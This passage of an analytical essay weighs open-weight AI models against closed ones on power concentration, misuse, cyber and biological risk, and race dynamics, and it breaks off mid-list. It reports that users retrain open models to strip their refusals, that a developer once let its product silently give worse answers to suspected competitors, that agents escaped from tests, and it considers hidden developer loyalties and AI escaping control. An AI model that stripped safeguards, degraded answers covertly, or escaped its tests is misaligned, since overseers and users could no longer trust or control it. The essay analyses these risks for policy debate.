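
Jeremy Howard (2023) gave a full version of the argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, which opposed a plan to license the most capable models. He reasoned that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose tool is harmless, so regulators would have to limit the public to a narrow service such as ChatGPT. People inside the companies would keep the full model, which they could study, retrain and use to build its successor faster. Howard feared that such groups could become more powerful than any state. He asked what would happen if, instead, "everyone got access to the full power of AI".

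In 2026, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski gave an example of the veto in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. Anthropic had adopted a policy under which its product could silently give worse answers to a customer who seemed to be using them to train a competing model. The company reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski was less troubled by the decision than by Anthropic having "assumed the decision was theirs to make". Such a policy could not have affected a customer who had downloaded the weights, because no company can change a copy on someone else's machine.

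### The cost of serving a free model

A copy of a model is little use to someone who can't run it. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in a 2023 paper that people were wrongly applying the promises of open-source software to AI. Ordinary software runs on a cheap laptop, whereas AI relies on costly resources "currently pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies", as Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes them. On this view, a company can give away a model and still keep its advantages in computing power, data, skilled staff and access to customers.

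Meta's Muse Spark Open shows how large the hardware advantage is. The model has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion at a time. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it fits on two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) cites an Apple figure of more than 36 tokens, or fragments of words, per second on four Macs.

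Suppose each person needs 5,000 tokens a day, a little under 4,000 words, and demand at busy times is twice the average. Four Macs could then serve about 300 people. To serve 10 million, a company would need to generate almost 1.2 million tokens per second at busy times. In the table, a Mac costs $10,000 and a data-centre server costs $400,000. The server generates 10,000 tokens per second by answering many people at once. These prices and the server's speed are invented.

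| | Four Macs | Chat service | Agent service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 300 | 10 million | 10 million |
| Tokens per user per day | 5,000 | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| Servers | None | 116 | About 11,600 |
| Cost of hardware | $40,000 | $46 million | $4.6 billion |
| Cost per user | $130 | $5 | $460 |

The figures leave out electricity, staff and processing users' prompts. The Macs might also do better if they handled several requests at once. Even so, the large chat service pays far less per user than the owner of four Macs, so free weights don't remove a large operator's advantage over a small one. The cost depends heavily on what people do with the model. A medium-sized company could afford to run a chat service for millions, but if each user had agents working all day, the hardware would cost billions.

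A hospital or newspaper could still run the model for its own staff and keep its files private. People who can't afford the hardware can rent access, and Meta named seven companies offering it on the day of release. If one of them raised its prices or refused a customer, the customer could move to another and keep using the same model. Customers of a closed model have less choice because its developer decides who may sell it.

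Moving is harder in practice. In a survey of developers by Mozilla, which favours open AI, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But projects with open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach regular use. Larger companies did no better with open models than small companies did, so Mozilla blames poor tools more than tight budgets. About a quarter of developers named each of these problems: security and legal compliance, maintenance, the cost of computing, and the complexity of running the model.

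### What rivals can build on

Developers with much less money than the leading American companies have come close to matching them. The research firm SemiAnalysis combined several tests into one score and gave Meta's open Llama 2 about 40 points, compared with 76 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model that scored 94, compared with 96 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to Interconnects, it competed with the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI although Moonshot had "far, far fewer resources".

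These results show that a small group can't easily keep the technology to itself, but not that shared weights were the reason, because Moonshot and DeepSeek trained these models themselves. Published research also helped, and some developers train their models on the answers of stronger ones, a method called distillation. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of doing this and that the Trump administration has promised to crack down on Chinese companies that distill American models. If open developers depend on distillation, the owners of closed models could slow them down by restricting access to those models.

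Widder, Whittaker and West also argued that some models marketed as "open" reveal little. Lambert's Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) distinguished open-weight developers such as Meta, Alibaba and Moonshot from open-source ones such as the non-profit Ai2, which also publish their training data and code. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, since Nvidia publishes much but not all of their training data.

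The difference affects how independent a rival can become. A company with only the weights can adapt the model to Swahili or to tax law, but it can't repeat the training with better data to make a successor. It has to wait for the original developer's next release or pay for its own training. In 2023 Howard put that cost at about $100 million, which he thought any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford. By 2026 Konwinski put the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions. Higher training costs make free weights more valuable to a company that can't train its own model, but they also make the company more dependent on whoever provides the weights.

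Howard expected volunteers to be able to pool their computers to train models, as they had for scientific projects. The leading open models on Lambert's timeline all came from companies rather than from volunteer networks.

Building on the same few models also creates a shared weakness. Bostrom warned that openness could make AI systems more alike, so that one flaw would appear in many of them. If a popular open model were secretly loyal to its developer, that loyalty could pass into thousands of products and give the developer influence over companies that thought they were independent. However, any researcher can look for such a loyalty once the weights are public.

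### Prices and market shares

Mozilla estimates that the price of using the cheapest model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold each year. In September 2026, the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on Artificial Analysis's index and cost 60% as much.

Open weights probably helped lower prices, because a host that pays nothing for a model can set its price just above its running costs. But chips and software also became more efficient over the same period, and closed developers competed with each other, and nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributed.

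In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its price for generated text by 2.3 to 4.6 times, the first increase in an open model's list price that Mozilla recorded. Open weights can limit such increases because other hosts can undercut DeepSeek if they can run its published models more cheaply. But if DeepSeek had been charging less than its costs, nobody could offer the old price for long, even if the licence allowed them to host the models.

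Open models have also won a large share of usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. In August 2026, eight of its ten most used models by volume were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese. DeepSeek overtook Google that month in number of requests, after Google had led for 51 weeks.

OpenRouter's figures probably overstate how far power has spread. The service attracts developers who like to compare models and prices, and its figures leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT directly or has a contract with Anthropic. Volume is also a poor measure of income, since people use cheap models for bulk work. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicted that open models would spread mainly through repetitive automated tasks, while closed companies might pull ahead by training continuously on feedback from their users. Those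 companies would then earn more and have more to spend on the next model.

Companies that connect developers to models can also gain power. On 19 August the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, one such service. Developers can use the same open models without OpenRouter, so Stripe would not be able to block access to them. But a service that many developers use by default can influence which models they try.

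### How far behind open models are

A downloaded model never gets worse, but newer models overtake it. For each open model, Raschka measured the delay between the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score and the day the open model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
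| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

The gap changes all the time. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days on 4 November 2026 to 93 on 3 December because no better open model appeared in between.

Public tests may make open models look better than they are, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests some time after January 2025. Open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. That analysis is older than Raschka's, so it is better evidence of the weakness of public tests than of the size of the gap today.

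Mozilla instead measured the length of the software tasks that a model completes about half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. By this measure, open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones. Task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. The trends probably won't continue unchanged, because copying a known method is easier than finding a new one, and a follower loses this advantage as it gets close to the leader.

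At the rate closed models are improving, a 93-day lag means that the leader can handle tasks about one and a half times as long. A company sorting invoices will hardly notice the difference and can save a good deal of money with an open model, but the lag may matter immediately to a team defending a bank's network against someone with the best model. Interconnects describes open models as in "a state of perpetual catch-up", because closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Open weights therefore spread power most in work where a model a few months behind is good enough, and least where people compete directly and a small advantage decides who wins.

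A developer's leaders and staff also have access to its unreleased models, so open weights do less to balance their power than the published gap between open and closed models suggests.

### Who releases the strongest models

Only a few companies release open models near the frontier. Lambert's timeline of key releases lists eight from 2023 and 2024, four of them from Meta. It lists ten from January 2025 to August 2026, nine of them from five Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai). The only American one was OpenAI's gpt-oss.

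American and European companies have since released more open-weight models. Meta published Muse Spark Open in October 2026. Amazon published Ergo on 1 December, but it was still about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. The French company Mistral has also released a model with a trillion weights.

Users still have more choice than closed models alone would offer. Someone whom the American closed developers refused to serve could download a Chinese model, and someone who distrusted China could choose an American or French one. Power has spread across countries and companies, and users have gained bargaining power, but far fewer people have gained any say in what developers build next. If the Chinese companies stopped releasing weights, because of pressure from their government or a need for income, the best remaining open model would be about six months behind the leading closed model, going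 by Ergo's lag in early December.

Licences can also let a developer block some uses of its model. The Open Source Initiative objected in July 2023 that Llama 2 was not open source because Meta restricted its use. Muse Spark Open comes with "limited commercial terms", which let many developers use it free. Although criminals can ignore such terms, honest companies that want to compete with Meta have to follow them.

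### What happens when hardware is scarce

Bostrom thought openness would make it less likely that one developer could monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. But he pointed out that it could also give more influence over AI to those who were already rich or powerful. Once developers share their algorithms, computing power matters more. Money can buy it, and governments can control it to some extent.

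He did not assume this would be bad. If AI development were closed, a small group might gain enormous power through a lucky discovery. Some people would rather influence went to existing governments, companies and ordinary citizens in proportion to what they already have.

The effect reverses if hardware is plentiful and developers are missing only an idea. Suppose one laboratory has 1,000 researchers and 100 others have 10 each. When everyone works in secret, each group has to discover everything itself, which favors large groups. If a group's chance of finishing first is proportional to the square of its size, the large laboratory has a 99% chance. When everyone shares their work and only one insight is missing, the chance might be proportional to size itself, which would reduce the large laboratory's chance to 50%. The numbers are invented, but the example follows Bostrom's reasoning that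 openness helps small groups when ideas are scarce and owners of hardware when computing power is scarce.

Computing power looks like the scarcer of the two today. Konwinski writes that access to it is growing scarcer at the frontier and that a few private companies hold the largest clusters of chips. Free weights spare the recipient the cost of training, but they don't remove the advantage of having more hardware. With identical weights, a company that owns 10,000 servers can run 10,000 times as many copies of a model as a charity that owns one.

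Bostrom also explained why an owner of hardware might give a model away. A mining company that invents a better way to extract ore can profit even if competitors copy the method, because it owns ore. Similarly, Amazon rents out computing power, and a free model may bring customers to its data centres. That gives Amazon a lasting commercial reason to release weights, but it also means that Amazon gains some of the power that closed developers lose through the release.

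Open weights still weaken any one company's control. A closed developer controls the model and usually the servers it runs on. The host of an open model controls only the servers, so a customer can take the model elsewhere if someone else has spare servers.

### Meta's promise to stay open

Meta's record since 2024 is a good test of Bostrom's warning that a developer can't credibly promise to share if it can change its mind.

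When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that open source would keep power from concentrating in a few companies (Fortune (2025)). He said Meta's models had to be open "generation after generation", according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing*. He also had a business motive. Apple had long restricted what Meta could offer on iPhones, and Zuckerberg did not want another company to have the same power over Meta's AI.

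By July 2025 Zuckerberg was writing about the risks of superintelligence and saying that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Meta then did not release the weights of its next leading model, Muse Spark. He changed course again, at least partly, on 10 August 2026, when Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer, under a permissive licence. In an essay published that day, he warned that everyone would be worse off if a select few individuals, businesses or governments controlled superintelligence.

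Two months later Meta launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. Three days later it released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as the Muse Spark 1.2 that Zuckerberg had discussed in August. The title of Chen (2026), *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, describes the compromise. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) contrasts this with Zuckerberg's recent suggestion that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret.

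Meta can defend the policy on the grounds that a stronger model may do more harm if misused, and that releasing a capable second-best model shares more than releasing nothing. Everyone who downloaded Llama 3.1 also still has it. But Meta's 2024 promise did not give those users a right to its best model in 2026. Meta has also published no performance data for Muse Wonder, so outsiders can't tell how much capability the company is withholding.

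Bostrom's warning therefore fits Meta well. Zuckerberg's stated principle hardly changed between 2024 and 2026, but Meta changed its practice at least twice. A business that had relied on Meta could still turn to Moonshot or Amazon, which suggests that several developers with their own reasons to release weights offer better protection than one developer's promise. That protection would fail if all the developers had the same reason to stop, such as a government ban or models that none of them considered safe to release.

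A developer could make its promise of openness more credible by signing a contract to publish each model's weights within, say, six months of launch, with an independent body deciding on any delay for safety. Another option is to have open models built by an organisation that has less to gain from keeping its weights closed. Konwinski wants a research commons with public and philanthropic money and enough computing power to work at the frontier. A Swiss public consortium has already trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded commons could not match the budgets of the largest private laboratories, so it would probably have to rely on new ideas to keep up.

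## Whether open-weight models increase misuse

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whether a newspaper or a criminal, no longer needs the developer's permission to use it. How much harm this adds depends on what criminals could already do with closed models, search engines or older software.

### What a developer gives up

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) traces both the benefits and the dangers of open weights to the control that a developer gives up by releasing them. That includes control over safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with the weights can train the refusals away and share the result with people who lack the skill to do it themselves. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the platform Hugging Face hosted more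 than 6,500 models labeled as altered in this way. Hugging Face later took down one that its creator marketed for cyberattacks but left similar ones up. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that retraining a model on harmless material can also weaken its safeguards unintentionally.

Developers of closed models keep more control, but that control is imperfect. A request to find flaws in a program may come from its owner or from a thief, and Kapoor and colleagues doubt that developers can reliably tell the two apart. Smith and colleagues cite research suggesting that many harms come less from openness than from the wide availability of capable models, since people also misuse closed models at scale.

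Open weights give defenders and researchers the same access as attackers. A hospital's security team can use an open model to check its software without sending the code to another company. Thinking Machines, which has released two open models, says in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that researchers learned how shallow models' refusals are only because they could study open weights. Because nobody can withdraw an open model, a scientist can repeat an experiment on it years later.

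### The marginal-risk test

Studies of misuse often count harm that would have happened anyway, such as when a model describes a dangerous virus using information anyone can find online. Kapoor and colleagues propose a six-step test to isolate the marginal risk. The table shows their answers for sexual images of real people made without consent.

| Step | What the analyst asks | Answer for sexual images |
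|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of acquaintances or public figures |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this happens without open models? | People have long used Photoshop, and users of a single Telegram bot made more than 100,000 images of women |
| 3. Existing defences | What already limits the harm? | Platforms can remove images, and a non-profit coordinates removal across sites |
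| 4. Marginal risk | What do open models add? | Someone can adapt a model to depict a particular person, and non-experts can then use it |
| 5. New defences | How easily can society respond? | The models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can keep them out of reach, but platforms can remove versions adapted for this purpose |
| 6. Uncertainty | What does the answer assume? | Even if future models are safer, people can keep using old ones and share the images privately |

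Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models add considerable risk here. This is probably the clearest case of harm from open weights, because the victims are identifiable and developers of closed image models can block such requests. The problem was continuing in June 2026, when Transformer, the news site that published Stokel-Walker's report, found that Hugging Face was hosting tools for making fake nude images of senior American political figures.

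Kapoor and colleagues applied the same test to software that finds security flaws automatically and reached a different conclusion, judging the added risk to be low. Attackers already had such tools, defenders could use them too, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. Under the sixth step, they stated that their judgment assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. By 2026, the last assumption looked doubtful.

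Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven analyses of misuse and found that six left at least one step of the analysis incomplete. Those six may still be right, but none could show on its own that open models had increased the danger.

Kapoor and colleagues also admit that their test isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. It provides no way to weigh risks against benefits, and it leaves out dangers nobody has thought of.

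### When small increments add up

The fourth step depends heavily on what a new open model is compared with. It rarely has an ability that the best closed models lack, so it may seem to add little compared with them, although its users escape monitoring. It often adds a little ability compared with earlier open models.

Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss in 2025, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and compared it with closed and open models. According to OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, this version was weaker than the company's closed model o3. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss "may marginally increase biological capabilities", but OpenAI judged that it did not substantially advance the frontier and released it.

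A release that slightly increases misuse may do no noticeable harm by itself, but small increases compound. Suppose each developer may release any model that raises the yearly damage from misuse by up to 4%. If 18 releases in a row each raise it by 4%, the damage roughly doubles, even though every developer stayed within the limit.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that researchers should disregard the excuse that a publication adds only a little, or that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Researchers should instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" A developer could apply this by comparing each release with the open models available on a fixed date, so that small increases in risk stay visible.

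One developer adhering to a fixed baseline alone may achieve little. If a competitor releases a similar model a month later, the careful developer has given up the benefits of openness and delayed the harm by a month. A fixed baseline would work much better if all developers followed it.

Passing the test at release also doesn't guarantee safety later. Tse and colleagues note that a model's risk can change even if its abilities stay the same, because someone may build better tools around it or hardware may become cheap enough for many more people to run it. Thinking Machines compared its models with existing open ones before release, but calls the finding from such a comparison "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether its models would make harmful abilities easier to use.

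### Borrowing from software security

Supporters of open release often appeal to computer security, where secrecy has a poor reputation. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. Designers who follow this principle can't rely on hiding flaws in their systems, and they can let outsiders look for those flaws.

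Kerckhoffs's principle applies poorly to open weights. A cipher protects against an enemy who lacks the key, but a downloaded model is controlled by the user whose requests it is supposed to refuse. In a closed system, the weights are more like the key, which must stay secret, than the design, which can be public. A developer could therefore publish how its safeguards work and still need to keep the weights secret.

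Under coordinated disclosure, security researchers who find a software flaw give the software's maker a fixed period, often 90 days, to repair it before they publish. OpenAI borrowed the idea in 2019 when it delayed releasing the larger versions of GPT-2, calling this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Shevlane and Dafoe describe how two master's students then built and published their own version to show that the delay was futile. The comparison with software flaws was strained because no company could issue a repair that stops readers from believing fake news articles.

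The record of open-source software is also mixed. In 2014 researchers found Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, the free software that encrypted much of the web's traffic. The bug let attackers read passwords from servers' memory. It had been in the public code for about two years, but few people had the time or money to check that code.

Ten years later, the Microsoft engineer Andres Freund investigated why logging in to a computer took half a second too long. He discovered that a trusted volunteer had hidden a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems. Freund could trace the cause because he could examine the software, and he raised the alarm before the back door reached most users. But he found it while looking into a delay, so public access had again not guaranteed that anyone would check the code for sabotage.

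Outsiders would find a model's weights harder to inspect than a program's code, because no one can read weights line by line. Open models are also harder to repair than closed ones, which their developers can correct for all customers. When the developer of an open model fixes a fault, everyone who built on the model has to install the new version.

### Why a virus is harder to patch

Shevlane and Dafoe explain that whether publication helps defenders more than attackers depends on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and can use it. It also depends on whether an effective remedy exists and how easily that remedy can reach everyone who needs it.

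Publication therefore helps some attackers much more than others. An intelligence agency may be able to make the discovery itself, and a petty thief may not be able to apply it. Attackers between these extremes gain most, which with model weights means people who can afford to run a model but not to train one.

Publishing a software flaw often does more good than harm, because the maker can usually write a repair within weeks, the repair removes the flaw completely, and computers can install it automatically. If a scientist publishes a way to make a virus more dangerous, defenders may need a vaccine, which can take years or never arrive, as with HIV. Even a successful vaccine has to be manufactured and given to people one by one.

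Other weaknesses fall between these two. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system. Criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. People can learn to distrust familiar voices, but then they lose a useful way to identify callers.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They were writing about models that imitated people. Today's models can also find software flaws, which can be repaired, so Shevlane and Dafoe's framework gives more reason for hope about hacking than about biology. But a single model can find thousands of flaws, and somebody has to repair each one before users can install the repairs. GLM-5.3's attacks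 on Firefox exploited the delay between a fix being published and reaching users' computers.

### Evidence on hacking

Open-weight models have become much better at hacking. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put them four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The open-weight models' safeguards barely hindered the testers.

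That month AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network. The full attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that, on average, the open model GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the best American closed models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result mainly applies to small, poorly protected organisations whose networks an attacker has already entered.

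Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its model GLM-5.3 because of the risk to cybersecurity, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In September, Anthropic found that the model turned known browser flaws into working attacks in 12% of attempts, Stokel-Walker reports. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its safeguards.

Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* points out that an attacker needs not only a model's weights but also software that lets the model act and enough hardware to run it. Attackers can rent the hardware, so it is a smaller obstacle than it sounds. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for a closed model of similar ability.

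There is much less evidence on how many real attacks open models have caused. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical flaws that became known in October 2026, which some people called "Black October". Hackers may also have stolen billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance that month, though Lambert warns that the industry had large thefts long before capable AI.

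Such events can't easily be blamed on open weights, because attackers can use closed models too, and a rise in reported flaws may partly mean that defenders are finding them first. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk. That conclusion no longer reflects what open models can do, but nobody has yet measured how much additional damage these models have caused.

### Evidence on biology

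The evidence that open models help people make biological weapons is weaker. Kapoor and colleagues cite two early studies in which language models did not provide significantly better access to the relevant information than the internet. They add that information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also has to do difficult practical work.

More recently, developers have tried to measure the worst case. Like OpenAI, Thinking Machines trained versions of its open models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on dangerous biology and hacking. These versions were no more dangerous than existing open models. This is reassuring about those models, which were much less capable than the best models, but less reassuring about future ones.

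The stakes could be far higher than in hacking. *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* estimates that releasing the weights of models able to help amateurs significantly would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. That is one person's guess, but it shows why a period without attacks is weak evidence that the risk is low. A 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills ten million people gives the same expected number of deaths, and there would be about a 90% chance of no such attack in a decade.

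The same essay argues that open weights can reduce the even larger danger of AI escaping human control, because they speed up safety research and raise public awareness of what AI can do. Someone who shares both views would have to weigh likely near-term deaths against a better chance of avoiding a worse disaster later.

### Removing dangerous training data

People can remove an open-weight model's refusals because the model still contains the dangerous knowledge. A developer can try to keep that knowledge out by removing the relevant material from the training data. Anyone who wants the model to have the ability then has to find suitable material and train the model on it.

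Thinking Machines expects filtering documents out of the training data to work better in biology than in some other fields. Much biological knowledge consists of specific experimental results and laboratory procedures, which a model learns from documents and can't easily work out for itself. Early experiments with filtering reduced models' dangerous abilities without harming unrelated ones. Filtering may still fail if a model reasons well enough to fill the gaps, or if the user gives it the missing documents.

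Hacking is harder to separate from useful work because it draws on general programming skill. Moonshot tried to separate them in Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material on cyberattacks from the model's training data and reinforcement learning exercises. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws.

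| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removals | 90.5% |

The filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The released model still solved more than twice as many as its predecessor, so its general improvement far outweighed the loss from filtering. It also remained excellent at programming, scoring within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents.

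*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Kimi K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's open model on this test, but the filtering put it slightly behind. Moonshot showed real restraint, but its standard is weak because it loosens as other developers release more capable open models. DeepSeek's release made a score of 81% acceptable, although it would have been a huge jump when Kimi K3 came out in July.

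Filtering also has a drawback for defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it, so a filtered model is probably worse at both.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. The company withheld the model from public release and started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software first. Thinking Machines compares this to coordinated disclosure.

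Restricted access limits misuse by outsiders in ways that open release can't. Anthropic could check who the users were, monitor them and cut them off. Many people without access also benefited, because when a browser's maker fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer.

The programme also gave the chosen organisations an advantage, because they could secure their own systems months before their competitors and learn to work with a stronger model. A small company whose software no member maintained had to wait. Whoever makes the flawed program gets the warning in ordinary coordinated disclosure, but Anthropic decided who would get the tool in Glasswing, and its own staff had access throughout.

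The head start was fairly short. In June, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. By September anyone could download GLM-5.3, which Lambert considers as good at hacking as Mythos Preview was. Lawfare reports that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, no longer think it possible to restrict such abilities to well-meaning users.

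Lambert goes further and argues that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had become open-weight in April. His evidence is that little had visibly changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. After the wave of flaws in October, he largely stood by this view but admitted he was nervous about it.

His comparison has a serious weakness, because defenders had already spent about five months repairing software with the help of Mythos and other models when GLM-5.3 came out. If the release did little damage, that may be partly because Glasswing worked. An open release in April would have given attackers the same ability before any of those repairs were made.

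Developers could keep the head start while sharing it more fairly. Thinking Machines suggests widening access in stages, from vetted defenders to monitored public use and then, if the evidence allows, to open weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly recommends basing each decision on demonstrated safety. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes a plan to scan selected non-commercial open-source projects for free, which would help some of the people least able to pay. But in all these schemes the developer could still choose who benefits first. It would be harder for the developer to favour its customers and allies if it published its criteria and let an independent body hear appeals from rejected organisations.

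## Competition between developers and the pressure to race

Project Glasswing could give defenders a head start only while Anthropic was ahead of its competitors. Competition can discourage a developer from abusing its power, because its customers and staff have somewhere else to go. But it also puts a developer that slows down at a disadvantage, which can discourage caution.

### How rivals can restrain one another

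A developer without serious competitors could charge what it liked, refuse service to anyone and ignore complaints. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that competition gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power".

Customers have little reason to leave over an abuse that doesn't affect them, so staff may be the stronger check. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. After a few recruits have done so, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", though he accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

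Amodei does not name the practices or the companies that copied them, and he is defending his own strategy. The mechanism is plausible because few people can do this work and companies compete hard for them. But it had not made developers much more transparent by December 2025, when Anthropic and other large developers still scored poorly on the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

Competitors can also expose each other's faults, as Anthropic did when it tested how well GLM-5.3 could hack. A company that sells closed models gains when an open one looks dangerous, so such findings deserve some suspicion, but anyone could download GLM-5.3's weights and repeat the test. Outsiders could not do this with a model that Anthropic uses only in-house. If Anthropic's leaders used such a model to dig up private material on legislators, OpenAI would probably hear of it only if an employee changed jobs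 and talked. Competitors also have little reason to publicise a fault they share. Anthropic and Meta did not reveal that their own agents had escaped from tests until OpenAI had announced its break-in.

Bostrom also doubted that many AI systems of similar ability would keep each other in check, as some people hope. Competition among modern humans did little to protect other human species, and many AIs might compete with each other while ignoring people's interests. Automated systems can fail together, as trading programs did in the "Flash Crash" of 2010. Even if a balance between AIs did make people safer, Bostrom reasoned, a single developer might be better placed to create it by building several AIs with matching abilities. That balance still might not last without a state strong enough to enforce the law on all the AIs.

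### What a close race takes away

Bostrom's main worry was that a close race leaves the leader no time for safety work. Suppose a developer finishes a very powerful system and needs six more months to design and test a way of controlling it. The developer can take the six months if its nearest competitor is two years behind, but if the competitor is one month behind, waiting that long means losing the lead to a developer that may be less careful.

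A safety measure can also make the system worse. Bostrom imagined a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a long lead could accept the slower speed until it found a better method. In a close race, that developer would lose to a competitor that left the safety measure out.

More competitors make both problems worse, because one reckless developer is enough to cause either. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of waiting when waiting is wise, the chance that all of them wait is 81% with two developers but only 35% with ten.

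In 2026 the leading developers could still delay training briefly without losing their lead. OpenAI paused some of its training twice. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). But in early December the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one, so if a leader stopped for six months, anyone might be able to download a better model than the leader's own.

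OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Executives who say this and keep going may be under real pressure, or they may find it convenient to blame their competitors. Jacob Coxon said that worried researchers carried on because they expected someone else to move faster, which suggests that at least some of the pressure is real.

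### A mathematical model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put this pressure into a simple model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
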